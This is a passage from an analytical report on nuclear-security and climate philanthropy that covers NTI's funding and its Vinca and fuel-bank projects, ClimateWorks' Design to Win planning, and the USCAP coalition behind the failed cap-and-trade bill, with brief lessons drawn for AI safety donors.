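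NTI could have avoided most of the loss if Turner had handed over the shares at the start and NTI had sold them. Because he promised installments, NTI carried the risk of a stock it didn't own and couldn't sell. Grantees may be in the same position today if their donors' fortunes are in AI company shares.

### Replacing Turner

In October 2002 the investor Warren Buffett pledged $2.5 million to NTI. "Up until now, we have basically been using Ted's money," Nunn said at the time. Buffett also became an adviser to the board, and the Georgia businessman J.B. Fuqua gave $1 million. In July 2003 NTI changed its legal status from private operating foundation to public charity, according to its *2003 Annual Report*. A private operating foundation runs its own projects, while the new status suited an organization that now had to raise money from many donors.

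ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* collects the tax filings that show how far it succeeded:

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| 2017 | 39.0 | 14.9 |
| 2018 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| 2019 | 40.9 | 24.6 |
| 2020 | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| 2021 | 12.2 | 21.7 |
| 2022 | 13.8 | 19.5 |
| 2023 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 26.1 |

NTI raised $110 million from 2017 to 2019. This probably includes some large gifts for later use, since charities generally record an unconditional multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. From 2020 to 2024 NTI spent about $7 million a year more than it received in contributions. Its net assets fell from $94.6 million at the end of 2020 to $76.4 million at the end of 2024. That is enough for nearly three years of spending, though donors may have restricted some of it to particular projects.

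The public versions of these filings don't name donors, but foundations have to list their own grants. Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, which compiles these lists, counts $68.7 million from 50 grantmakers between 2019 and 2025. The Buffett family's Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation gave the most, $21 million, a little under a third of the total. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation was second with $14.3 million, but it passes on money for many individual clients, so the original giver may be unknown. The lists don't include gifts that individuals make directly.

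In 2025 individuals supplied 47 percent of NTI's revenue, foundations 31 percent, corporations 19 percent and non-U.S. governments 3 percent, according to NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026). Neither Turner, who co-chaired the board until he died in May 2026, nor his foundation is on the report's list of donors of $500 or more that year. So NTI seems to have stopped depending on its founder's money while he was still alive, which few organizations with a single donor manage. But the percentages don't show how many people gave the 47 percent, and one or two of them could have given most of it.

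Corporate money has its own complications. NTI's donors in 2025 included the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation and the foundation of Southern Company, an American utility that runs nuclear plants. NTI doesn't say how much either gave. That year, NTI and two partners promoted bulk orders of new reactors. But NTI opposes some of the industry's ideas, notably reprocessing, which extracts weapons-usable plutonium from spent fuel.

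### Buying a government's consent

NTI explained its method in its *2002 Annual Report*. Only governments have the money and legal authority for most of the work of securing weapons, so NTI looked for small payments it could make that would get governments to act. It promised to stay out of work that was inherently a government's job, except for education and demonstration projects meant to "show the way".

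Buffett supplied a calculation to show why small improvements matter. If the chance that someone uses a weapon of mass destruction is 10 percent in any year, the chance of getting through 50 years without an attack is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the chance of avoiding an attack is 60.5 percent. NTI mistakenly concluded that a tenfold reduction in the yearly risk would make the world 120 times less likely to suffer an attack in that time. The world would be about 120 times more likely to avoid an attack, but the chance of suffering one would fall from 99.5 percent to 39.5 percent, a factor of about 2.5. That is still a large benefit, although the 10 percent was Buffett's assumption and nobody knows the real figure.

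The best example of the method is the Vinca institute near Belgrade, then in Yugoslavia and now in Serbia. Its research reactor held 48 kilograms of fresh highly enriched uranium, enough for two and a half bombs, under poor security. The American, Russian and Yugoslav governments all wanted to move it to Russia. But the site also held 2.4 tons of radioactive spent fuel, and Yugoslavia would not release the uranium unless somebody helped pay to deal with the spent fuel. According to NTI (2002), the U.S. government had no authority to pay for that. At the State Department's request, NTI committed up to $5 million toward managing the spent fuel and dismantling the reactor.

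On August 22, 2002, the uranium left Belgrade by air for a Russian institute, where workers were to dilute it until it was useless for weapons. The State Department then pledged to secure the uranium at 24 similar reactors, and in 2003 Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also removed uranium from Bulgaria and Romania.

Nunn believed that the project would not have gone ahead without NTI. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had less of a stake in the claim and called NTI's efforts "critical", though he may have been being polite to a donor. The best evidence that NTI was needed is that Yugoslavia had set a condition the United States could not legally meet. A European government might eventually have paid, but the uranium would have stayed behind a weak fence until then.

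NTI's other claims of leverage are weaker. It gave the IAEA $1.15 million for nuclear security and said the grant helped bring in more than $26 million from over two dozen countries. After the September 11 attacks, those countries had good reasons to give anyway. NTI also listed a joint statement by Presidents Bush and Putin and a $20 billion promise from the G8, the group of large industrial countries, among the "results" of its campaign for a global partnership against terrorism. It had campaigned for both, but so had many others.

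### The fuel bank

The fuel bank was a much larger use of the same method. A country with nuclear power plants needs enriched uranium, and it may build its own enrichment plant if it fears that suppliers will cut it off. The same technology can enrich uranium for weapons, as NTI's *2007 Annual Report* points out. A reserve of reactor fuel under IAEA control would weaken the argument for building such plants.

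In September 2006 NTI offered the IAEA $50 million of Buffett's money to start the reserve, on two conditions to be met within two years. The agency had to take the steps needed to set up the reserve, and its member states had to contribute another $100 million in cash or uranium. NTI extended the deadline, and by March 2009 the United States had promised about $50 million, the European Union up to 25 million euros, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million.

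Raising the money proved easier than setting up the bank. Some developing countries suspected that the bank would become a reason to deny them enrichment technology, and the IAEA's board did not approve it until December 2010. Kazakhstan agreed to host it and opened the storage building in 2017. The 90 tons of uranium arrived in late 2019, thirteen years after Buffett's offer.

To meet Buffett's conditions, governments put up two dollars for each of his, a good result by the standard NTI set itself. The bank's effect on nuclear weapons is much harder to judge. No country appears to have bought fuel from it, but that is to be expected of insurance nobody has needed. There is also no clear case of a government dropping enrichment plans because of the bank, and Iran, the country that caused the most concern in 2006, kept enriching.

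### Scoring governments

Since 2012 NTI has also published the Nuclear Security Index, produced with the Economist's research arm. The index scores countries on how well they protect material that thieves could use in a bomb. A low public score is meant to embarrass a government or help officials who already want reform.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's first index counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material, and its second, in 2014, counted 25. The nuclear summits that President Obama began in 2010, and American money for removing the material, explain the drop better than the index's scores do. Some of the countries that left the list, such as Ukraine and Mexico, had promised at the 2010 summit to give up their material, before the index existed.

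Later results are worse. In its account of 2023, NTI claimed credit for holding governments "accountable for deteriorating nuclear security conditions". It had already published five editions of its index, so public scoring had not prevented the decline, though security might have become worse without it. To show that the scores had an effect, an independent study would have to find governments that changed a particular rule because of a particular score, and there seems to be little public evidence of this kind.

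### Biology and AI

Biology is now NTI's largest program, with $4.8 million of its $23.2 million in spending in 2025. NTI's unit for AI and other emerging technologies spent about $850,000, or 4 percent of the total, though some of the biology money also goes to AI.

NTI's early biological work resembled its work at Vinca. In 2002 it helped the World Health Organization create an emergency fund for disease outbreaks, which supported the teams that went to Vietnam and China during the SARS epidemic a year later. Its recent biological work has been mostly meetings and advice. In 2025 NTI ran an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in which fictional extremists used AI to engineer a virus, and it started a forum on biological risks from AI for companies, academics and officials. The forum published a statement signed by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among others. NTI does not point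 to any law or company rule that changed as a result. Its 2024 agreement among funders of biological research, who commit to assess the risks of projects before paying for them, may have more effect, because those funders control the money.

NTI also has less money for large payments than Turner's pledge had suggested. Another $5 million commitment, the amount it offered for Vinca, would equal more than a fifth of its annual spending.

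### Speed and authority

A single donor let Nunn open NTI within months and hire former officials who knew where the gaps in government programs were. He did not have to persuade a committee of foundations that they should deal with spent fuel in Belgrade. But relying on one donor also meant that a fall in one company's shares left NTI short of cash within two years. The speed was also less useful than it seems, because private money is fast only when the obstacle is a payment that a government cannot make. The fuel bank needed the agreement of dozens of governments, so Buffett's money went unused for years.

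It is harder to say who gave NTI permission to act in matters of national security. NTI says it keeps governments fully informed, and at Vinca the State Department had asked for its help. Its early board included two sitting U.S. senators, members of the Russian and British parliaments and a former defense secretary. This made NTI credible abroad, but it also made NTI less separate from the people who might have questioned it. In *Proliferation Threats Facing the United States* (Curtis, 2003), NTI's president testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and thanked its chairman, Nunn's old partner Richard Lugar, for his regular guidance as a member of NTI's board.

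At Vinca a private donor paid for something that Congress had not authorized the government to pay for. This did little harm, since Congress had probably never considered spent fuel in Yugoslavia, and NTI announced the payment the day after the flight. Nunn said that the right solution was for Congress to give officials more flexibility. But an administration could use the same kind of gift to get around a deliberate refusal. In the 1980s Reagan's aides raised private and foreign money for rebels in Nicaragua after Congress cut off military aid. NTI's rule against doing a government's job would prohibit such a gift, but NTI wrote the rule and decides when it applies.

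## The Energy Foundation, ClimateWorks and planned climate giving

Unlike NTI, which began with one donor and then looked for others, American climate philanthropy began with several donors who pooled their money in one organization and let its staff choose the grants. The Rockefeller Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and MacArthur set up the Energy Foundation this way in 1991. In 2008 the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations did the same on a far larger scale with ClimateWorks, and gave it a plan that sorted the world's options for reducing emissions by how many tons each could cut.

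### One office for several foundations

The Energy Foundation pools money from other foundations and regrants it. According to *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (2018), by Nisbet, a communication scholar at Northeastern University, its main function was to concentrate money on policies that move markets toward renewable energy and efficiency. Pooling also kept the foundations from paying twice for the same work. The Hewlett and Packard foundations joined later.

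The Energy Foundation says it helped pass renewable portfolio standards in dozens of states during its first 20 years. These laws require utilities to buy a growing share of their power from sources such as wind and solar. The foundation also claims to have launched a wind industry in the Midwest and a solar industry on the West Coast.

Critics thought that concentrating grantmaking in one office gave one set of ideas too much power. The journalist Mark Dowie argued in a 2002 history of American foundations that the Energy Foundation accommodated the utilities' wish for deregulation and sidelined consumer groups. He also reported that it kept grantees "on a short lease" by warning dissenters that they might lose their funding. In 2007, the scholars Delfin and Tang examined grants by the Energy Foundation, Hewlett, Packard and others and found that local activist groups received money as well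 as national ones. Their count contradicts the charge that only insiders got grants, but it doesn't measure whether grantees felt free to object.

### Sorting options by the ton

In 2007 six foundations, including Hewlett, Packard and the Energy Foundation, paid a San Francisco consultancy for a global plan. The result was California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). The consultants consulted more than 150 experts and worked in roughly three steps:

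1. They set a target. Keeping warming below 2 degrees Celsius meant cutting annual emissions in 2030 by at least 30 billion tons, about half of what the world would otherwise emit.
2. They added up the known ways to cut emissions for less than $100 a ton. These came to about 25 billion tons, so the last 5 billion would have to come from measures nobody had yet identified.
3. They applied three filters to find the options where donors could help most, which left about 11 billion tons.

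The first filter was lock-in, the risk of building something that pollutes for decades. China was then building the equivalent of two 500-megawatt coal plants a week, and each would run for more than 50 years.

When the consultants filtered measures by cost, they kept many of the cheapest, such as better insulation, because something other than price was blocking them. With insulation, for instance, a developer pays for it but the tenant gets the savings. They also kept some expensive technologies that needed help to become affordable. They dropped many mid-priced measures because a price on carbon would make them worthwhile without a donor's help.

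Finally, the plan narrowed its focus by region. Nearly half of the possible emissions cuts were in the United States, the European Union, China and India, so it concentrated on those four and on the tropical forests of the Amazon, the Congo and Indonesia.

These are some of the strategies that survived, with the consultants' estimates:

| Strategy | Cut in 2030 emissions (billion tons) | Giving needed per year ($ million) |
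|---|---|---|
| Pay to keep tropical forests standing | 2.0 | 10–20 |
| Make new buildings and appliances efficient | 1.7 | 90–100 |
| Replace coal power with renewables and gas | 1.5 | 40–50 |
| Capture and bury carbon from coal plants | 1.3 | 30–40 |
| Contain the growth of driving | 0.2 | 40–50 |
| Pass strong carbon laws and treaties | no estimate | 60–70 |

Foundations were spending about $210 million a year on climate, and the consultants wanted about $600 million more. Their plan gives more money to reducing driving than to forests, even though they estimated that spending on forests would cut about 30 times as many tons of emissions per dollar. They probably distrusted such precise comparisons, and they warned that their estimates were uncertain.

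### What the tons left out

The plan estimated how much each strategy could cut emissions if it succeeded, but not how likely it was to succeed. Accounting for that likelihood can reverse a ranking. A strategy that would cut 1.3 billion tons but has a one-in-ten chance of working has an expected value of 130 million tons, less than a certain cut of 200 million.

This mattered most for carbon laws, which the consultants treated as the basis for everything else. They wrote that a carbon price in the United States and Europe was "not a question of 'if'" but of when and how. Europe already had a carbon market, but the American cap-and-trade bill died in the Senate in 2010. The consultants did consider politics in China and India, where they thought national caps were too hard to win. China has since opened a national carbon market, though without a fixed limit on total emissions, while the United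 States still has no national carbon price.

They also gave little thought to public support. They recommended educating voters through the media and forming coalitions to oppose new coal plants. But they had no program for organizing people who might punish a senator for voting against climate legislation, and it is hard to estimate how many tons of emissions such a program would cut.

Other omissions were deliberate. The consultants did not study adaptation, or preparing for unavoidable warming, although they told foundations not to neglect it. They passed over farming and waste, which together offered about 5 billion tons of possible emissions cuts. They said the world needed more nuclear power, but called it "polarizing" and left it out of the donors' priorities.

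The method also tends to undervalue technologies that get cheaper as people buy more of them. The consultants called their estimates for renewables conservative, but still considered coal plants with carbon capture essential. Solar power then became much cheaper, while carbon capture at power plants remained rare.

Donors to AI safety could not easily copy this method, because they have no unit like the ton of emissions. They can count papers or trained researchers, but nobody knows how much risk each one removes.

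### A billion dollars on a grid

The Hewlett Foundation committed $500 million to ClimateWorks, the largest grant Hewlett had ever made, and the three founders together committed more than $1.1 billion, according to Hewlett's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. Hewlett's commitment alone nearly equals what MacArthur gave to nuclear security in forty years.

The people who wrote the plan also had a stake in carrying it out. Hal Harvey, who had run the Energy Foundation before joining Hewlett, sat on the report's steering committee and became ClimateWorks' first chief executive. CEA Consulting's *A coordinated philanthropic approach to climate change* describes how the firm later helped design ClimateWorks and recruit its senior staff. The Energy Foundation, which had helped pay for the report, received about $76 million from ClimateWorks between 2011 and 2015.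 Few of the people involved had a reason to ask whether the world needed another large regranter, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

ClimateWorks paid McKinsey, the management consultancy, nearly $45 million, mostly to develop the strategy further. That was about a fifth of what all the foundations in the 2007 survey together spent on climate in a year. *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020), an Inside Philanthropy article, describes the result as a grid of six regions and five sectors, with an estimate of the possible emissions cuts in each square. Staff called it the Sudoku. ClimateWorks then funded regional foundations and networks of experts on subjects such as building codes and vehicle standards. In China, for example, it funded a program that helped cement factories adopt cleaner methods.

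ClimateWorks also spent heavily to promote a global agreement at the 2009 Copenhagen conference and the American cap-and-trade bill. The two efforts failed within about a year of each other.

Hewlett and Packard commissioned a 64-page case study of these early years from Gayle Peterson, a consultant on philanthropy. She found that ClimateWorks lacked a clear structure, took feedback badly and had not attracted other funders. She also thought its approach was too reductionist to cope with changing attitudes and outside events. She later called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust".

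Marc Gunther's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2018) reports that an independent study of ClimateWorks, probably the source of these findings, became public when WikiLeaks published the emails of John Podesta, a ClimateWorks board member. The study described the effort as both "brilliant" and "an epic failure". As of 2018 ClimateWorks had not put it on its website. Hewlett and Packard deserve credit for paying for such a frank evaluation, but other donors would have learned more if they had been able to read it.

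### Where the grants went

Nisbet studied how funders responded to the defeat. He compiled 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States from 2011 to 2015. He chose foundations that were large or had a distinctive approach, and found most of the grants in their databases and tax filings. He assigned each grant to one category by its main purpose, using the grant's description, the recipient's website and the foundation's documents. He doesn't report having a second person check the categories.

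| Main purpose | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilization | 151.5 | 27.2% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25.2% |
| Climate policy, greener cities and adaptation | 91.4 | 16.4% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13.0% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12.5% |
| Public transport and clean vehicles | 21.0 | 3.8% |
| Other low-carbon technology | 10.5 | 1.9% |

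The total is probably too low. Nisbet had only two of the five years of data for both ClimateWorks and Bloomberg's foundation, and he left out one of the original allies, the Sea Change Foundation, because it published too little.

He concludes that funders still favored large national groups that work through policy analysis, lobbying and lawsuits, and says that 20 organizations received more than half of the money. In his tables, they received $230.4 million, or 41 percent. He did not code grants as insider or outsider, so his conclusion about what funders favored depends on who the recipients were. The Sierra Club, which received the most, $48.9 million, worked with local groups to close coal plants. Two others mainly ran public campaigns, and another two passed money on to smaller groups. The other 15 received about $125 million, or 23 percent, which is a lot for so few professional groups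 but not a majority.

His evidence on grassroots work is stronger. Grants for direct public mobilization on climate, renewable energy, fracking and the fossil fuel industry totaled about $43 million, or 8 percent of all the funding. About $26 million of that went to the Nature Conservancy and to the Partnership Project, a joint campaign of the big environmental groups. All other groups received about $17 million, or 3 percent of all the funding, although some of the Sierra Club's grants for work on coal also paid for local organizing.

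Funders had largely abandoned carbon pricing. Over five years they gave about $740,000 to promote a carbon tax or cap-and-trade, while *Design to Win* had recommended at least $60 million a year for carbon laws and treaties worldwide. Funders moved toward states and cities, and the Kresge Foundation paid for much of the new work on adaptation.

They gave $1.3 million for carbon capture and nothing to promote nuclear power. The 2007 plan, which critics often blame for the narrow choice of technologies, explains the lack of nuclear grants but not the small sum for carbon capture. It called for $30 million to $40 million a year for carbon capture worldwide, which American funders seem to have ignored. They may have cared more about what their usual grantees wanted to work on.

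According to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which helped pay for Nisbet's study, had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power. Nisbet says his sponsors had no influence on the work, and others can check his main finding against the foundations' public records.

### From spending the money to counting it

ClimateWorks changed its approach under Charlotte Pera, who became its president in 2012. That November, about 20 people from the three founding foundations met at Hewlett to discuss what to do next. The meeting grew into the Funders Table, a regular gathering of climate donors that by 2020 had members from roughly 20 American and European institutions. ClimateWorks no longer expected them to adopt its plan. It built a database of who was funding what and where, and organized groups of donors around subjects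 such as cooling and clean transport. It still made grants, mostly for work that crossed borders, and only 12 percent of its funding supported work in the United States.

Inside Philanthropy's article gives some reasons to doubt how much changed. Many of the largest grants still went to the Energy Foundation, the European Climate Foundation and similar intermediaries. Edouard Morena, a scholar of climate philanthropy, called it "a very closed kind of network". Larry Kramer, then Hewlett's president and a ClimateWorks board member, said ClimateWorks had kept paying these groups because it thought they would otherwise stop sharing information. He said this turned out to be untrue and the payments would end within a year or two.

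Around 2017 ClimateWorks and its funders also stopped looking for the largest emissions cuts by 2030 and began asking how to reach net zero by 2050. They could no longer leave out slow or expensive cuts, because a plan for net zero has to deal with every source of emissions, so ClimateWorks added work on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Kramer recalled realizing that "we need to rethink the whole strategy". The 2007 plan's ranking had also depended on its deadline, although its estimates in tons had looked objective.

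### The case for planning

Defenders of planned giving can point out that the numbers made large grants possible. A trustee willing to spend $500 million on climate change needs some reason to choose buildings over cars, and most foundations had no staff who could give one. Hewlett's account calls the 2007 report philanthropy's "first credible battle plan" on climate. But Peterson found that ClimateWorks failed to draw in other funders, so the plan seems to have persuaded mainly the foundations that had commissioned it. Free advice may have done more for newcomers. In 2019 ClimateWorks spun off one of its projects as the Climate Leadership Initiative, which helps wealthy donors choose grants.

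Technology policy also advanced, especially in the states. The 2007 report claims that $23 million in grants supported the renewable standards that 23 states had adopted by then, and that these laws would avoid half a billion tons of emissions by 2030. By 2018, 29 states had such standards, and Gunther, who thinks climate philanthropy has failed overall, credits the Energy Foundation with laying the groundwork. Nisbet, in *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)* in Issues in Science and Technology, calls California the funders' brightest success. The state combined renewable mandates with efficiency rules, and electricity demand fell while its economy and population grew. He also cites research that the cost of solar panels would not have fallen 99 percent since the early 1990s without the kind of market-building policies that foundations favored. Government research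 and Chinese overproduction mattered too.

The estimate for China shows how these calculations can give donors credit for other people's work. The 2007 report credits philanthropy with avoiding half a billion tons there, at 507 tons per dollar, by developing equipment standards and helping the government reach efficiency agreements with about 1,000 large industrial firms. This implies that donors spent about $1 million. They may have paid for useful advice, but the government imposed the policy and the factories paid for the equipment. Both the American and the Chinese estimates also came from organizations in the field, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Energy Foundation.

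ClimateWorks can be credited with less in Europe. It sent large grants through the European Climate Foundation, and its network has close ties to European policymakers, but Europe had a carbon market before ClimateWorks existed.

The campaign against coal is a better test because plants either close or stay open. Nisbet's sample includes about $35 million that Bloomberg and MacArthur gave the Sierra Club for the campaign. Many plants closed, but fracking had made natural gas so cheap that old coal plants could no longer compete. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* describes gas as the largest contributor to the fall in American emissions for over a decade. Lawsuits and local opposition probably affected which plants closed first, and perhaps how soon, more than whether coal declined.

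Gunther argues, more harshly, that philanthropy should be judged by outcomes, and that annual global emissions rose from 35 billion tons to nearly 50 billion in two decades. Total emissions are a fair test of whether the problem is solved, but they don't show whether the grants helped, since emissions might have risen faster without them. Bridgespan's *Winning on Climate Change* argues that efforts to cut emissions have already lowered the warming expected by the end of the century to about 3 degrees. That estimate reflects everything governments and companies did, so it doesn't show how much donors contributed.

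Some funders have accepted part of the criticism. Justin Guay, a program officer at Packard, told Gunther that they had been "too technocratic, too top down, and, quite frankly, politically naïve". They disagree about what should replace the old approach. Some pay progressive groups to win elections, while others, including Hewlett, also fund conservative and free-market groups that might win over Republicans. Gunther thinks the two approaches work against each other, since campaigns against pipelines and fracking please activists but repel Republicans.

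### How much money there is

From 2008 to February 2018, ClimateWorks took in $1.3 billion and the Energy Foundation $940 million, by Gunther's count. The two sums overlap because ClimateWorks passed some of its money to the Energy Foundation. Both spent a lot of their money abroad.

Climate philanthropy has grown much faster than either the Energy Foundation or ClimateWorks. ClimateWorks estimates that foundations gave between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion to limit climate change in 2019, twice as much as in 2015 and eight times as much as in 2008. The eightfold figure probably overstates the growth, since the 2007 survey behind the early estimate covered only 28 foundations, mostly American. The 2019 total was about 35 times what private donors were giving to nuclear issues, but less than 2 percent of all philanthropic giving. ClimateWorks' spending stayed between $76 million and $94 million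 a year from 2016 to 2020. It had about 40 backers by then, but it controlled a much smaller share of climate funding than its founders had intended.

Donors' pledges are hard to compare with these totals. In 2018, 29 foundations promised $4 billion over five years, or $800 million a year. Foundations were already giving about that much in 2015, so much of the money may not have been new. In late 2017, the Hewlett Foundation promised $600 million over ten years, after two policy experts it had commissioned evaluated whether philanthropy was on the right path to the deep emissions cuts needed to keep warming below 2 degrees.

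In July 2024 the Hewlett Foundation chose a new priority for the next five years, helping to carry out existing climate commitments (*Global Climate Initiative Strategy 2024 2029*, 2024). The plan made sense when governments had promised more than they had delivered. But in January 2025 President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement for a second time, and that July Congress cut back many of the clean-energy tax credits it had passed in 2022. In March 2025 Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy, another large American climate funder, dismissed its policy teams in the United States and Europe. Hewlett's American work, like MacArthur's bet on weapons material, depended on a friendly president, and it now has fewer federal commitments to carry out.

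## Business coalitions for climate law and for AI

The foundations behind ClimateWorks wanted an American law limiting carbon emissions. The environmental groups they funded tried to win one by first making a deal with companies that would have to pay for it. They did this through the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of corporations and environmental organizations that went public in January 2007. A cap-and-trade bill modeled partly on USCAP's proposals passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate in 2010. AI developers have since formed groups too, but these differ from USCAP in their membership and in what they ask for.

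### Unequal costs under one cap

USCAP grew out of talks that began in 2004 among Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), Jonathan Lash of the World Resources Institute and Jeffrey Immelt, chief executive of General Electric. Ten large companies joined at the start. Together they were worth more than $750 billion, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007). By January 2009 USCAP had 26 member companies, including Duke Energy, DuPont, Shell and ConocoPhillips, and five environmental groups, including EDF and NRDC, the group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

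A carbon price would have affected these companies very differently. General Electric was the country's largest maker of wind turbines and expected to profit. DuPont had already cut its emissions by 72 percent since 1990, while Duke ran 20 coal-burning power plants. But they all believed regulation was coming, according to the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley in *The Too Polite Revolution*. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases. The companies preferred a single national market to separate laws in 50 states or EPA rules that could change with each president.

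They bargained mostly over permits. At $15 for a permit to emit one ton, a utility that emits 10 million tons a year would spend $150 million if the government auctioned the permits, and nothing if the government gave it enough of them free. Even with free permits, the utility would have a reason to pollute less, because it could sell the ones it didn't use. So the environmental groups could offer free permits without giving up the cap, and every company wanted a formula for distributing them that favored its own industry.

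Staff from the member organizations met at the Meridian Institute, a mediation firm in Washington, and had to reach consensus on each point. "We would have all-day meetings, literally thousands of hours in that room," a DuPont manager recalled.

### What foundations paid for

USCAP itself was cheap, with members paying dues of up to $100,000 a year. Foundations funded the environmental groups in the coalition and the campaign around it. In 2009 the Sea Change Foundation, which a hedge fund manager had set up three years earlier, gave NRDC $2.9 million and EDF $1.5 million to educate the public about climate and clean energy. Hewlett and ClimateWorks together gave more than $14 million to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington group that supported cap-and-trade.

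The largest sum went to Clean Energy Works, a field and advertising campaign that began only after the House vote. It received as much as $50 million, mainly from Sea Change and the Energy Foundation. The campaign's head, Paul Tewes, estimated that supporters spent at least $100 million on the Senate fight. The oil and gas industry spent $175 million on lobbying alone in 2009, though not all of it on climate.

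Betsy Taylor, who had chaired a coalition of grassroots climate groups, thought the funders were too close to one another. Four foundations and the Energy Foundation dominated the field, and "they all fund each other and are all advised by a handful of people," she told Bartosiewicz and Miley. EDF spent half of its program budget on climate in 2009, so it would have been hard for EDF to decide that the bill was no longer worth having.

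### From the blueprint to the House bill

USCAP published its proposal, the *Blueprint for Legislative Action*, five days before Barack Obama took office. NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009) lists the main terms. Emissions would fall 80 percent below their 2005 level by 2050, and companies could meet part of their obligation by paying for cuts elsewhere (offsets). A "significant portion" of permits would initially go to the companies under the cap and to the industries the cap hurt most. The National Wildlife Federation had already quit because it wanted a stronger plan. The coalition never invited the leading wind and solar companies.

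Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who chaired the House energy committee, urged Krupp to ask for deeper emissions cuts. Krupp replied that the companies would be flexible about cuts if they got free permits. Waxman was surprised to hear an industry argument from an environmentalist.

The bill that left his committee in May 2009 followed the blueprint closely. Obama had campaigned on auctioning every permit, but the bill gave 85 percent of them away, mostly to electric utilities. It would have cut emissions to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020. Carbon emissions in 2005 were nearly 20 percent higher than in 1990, so this would have returned the country roughly to its 1990 level. The environmental groups had entered the talks wanting emissions cut to 25 to 40 percent below the 1990 level.

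The House passed the bill on June 26 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, so it would have failed without those Republican votes.

### The Senate and the companies that hedged

Caterpillar, a founding member of USCAP, withdrew its support for the bill on the day of the House vote, and ConocoPhillips came out against it because it gave oil refiners too few free permits. Both left the coalition in February 2010, along with BP. Many of the companies that stayed also belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers or the American Petroleum Institute, which opposed climate legislation. But in September 2009 three utilities in the coalition, PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon, said they were leaving the Chamber over its position on climate.

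In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to end a filibuster. Democrats and their allies held about that many seats, but several represented coal and oil states and would not vote for a cap. In August 2009 protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted House members who had voted for the bill. Senator Lindsey Graham, the only Republican still helping to write a Senate version, pulled out in April 2010. That same week a BP drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made it harder to win over oil-state senators with concessions on drilling. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on the bill in July without holding a vote.

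### Skocpol's argument

The best-known explanation of the defeat comes from *Naming the Problem* (2013), in which Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the coalition had a weak bargaining position and misjudged who could deliver votes.

A company in USCAP could negotiate favorable terms and then let its trade association oppose the result. The environmental groups had no such alternative and had to defend each concession to keep the coalition together, so they kept making more.

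The coalition also assumed that business could win over Republican senators. But by 2009 Republicans had more reason to fear a primary challenge from the right than the disapproval of chief executives. John McCain, who had sponsored earlier cap-and-trade bills, faced such a challenge in 2010 and stopped promoting cap and trade. Republican support for environmental legislation in Congress had already fallen from 19 percent of votes in 1994 to 10 percent in 2004.

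Supporters also gave ordinary people little reason to defend the bill. Opponents claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year, a figure Democrats disputed, while supporters ran vague advertisements about jobs and energy independence. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of Americans could identify cap-and-trade as an environmental policy.

Skocpol compares the climate campaign with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations that campaigned for the 2010 health law. It raised about $47 million, including $27 million from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies, and had organizers in dozens of states before Obama took office. When Democrats lost their 60th Senate seat in January 2010, its local groups pressed House members to pass the health bill, but nobody did the same for the climate bill.

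### The replies

Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* gives the simplest reply to Skocpol, that the bill would have passed and people would now praise USCAP's strategy if the recession had come at another time or the filibuster had not applied. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* rejects her claim that cooperation between companies and environmental groups was the main problem.

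Skocpol answers that the health law passed in the same recession. She points out that supporters of both bills blamed Obama's passivity in almost the same words, and that he lobbied for the House climate bill months before he did so for health care. These are fair points, but the recession probably hurt the climate bill more than the health bill. Health reform offered insurance to people who were afraid of losing their jobs, while a carbon price would have raised their energy costs.

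The objection based on the Senate's rules is stronger, and Skocpol accepts part of it. She calls the defeat unsurprising, given the 60-vote bar and the regional split among Democrats. Health reformers got all 60 members of the Democratic caucus to vote for their bill, then finished it through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Senate had voted 67 to 31 in April 2009 against using that procedure for a climate bill.

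Her account of the Republican Party also weakens the case for her remedy. If the Tea Party could punish any Republican who compromised, a network of unions and consumer groups would not have changed Republican senators' minds. It might have won over a few Democrats, but the bill needed several more votes than that. There was also more organizing than her account suggests. Al Gore's climate group had 240 campaign and field staff for the Senate fight, and Clean Energy Works had about 200 organizers in 28 states. Both groups started late and said little about the bill itself, which supports a narrower criticism of how the bill's supporters spent their money.

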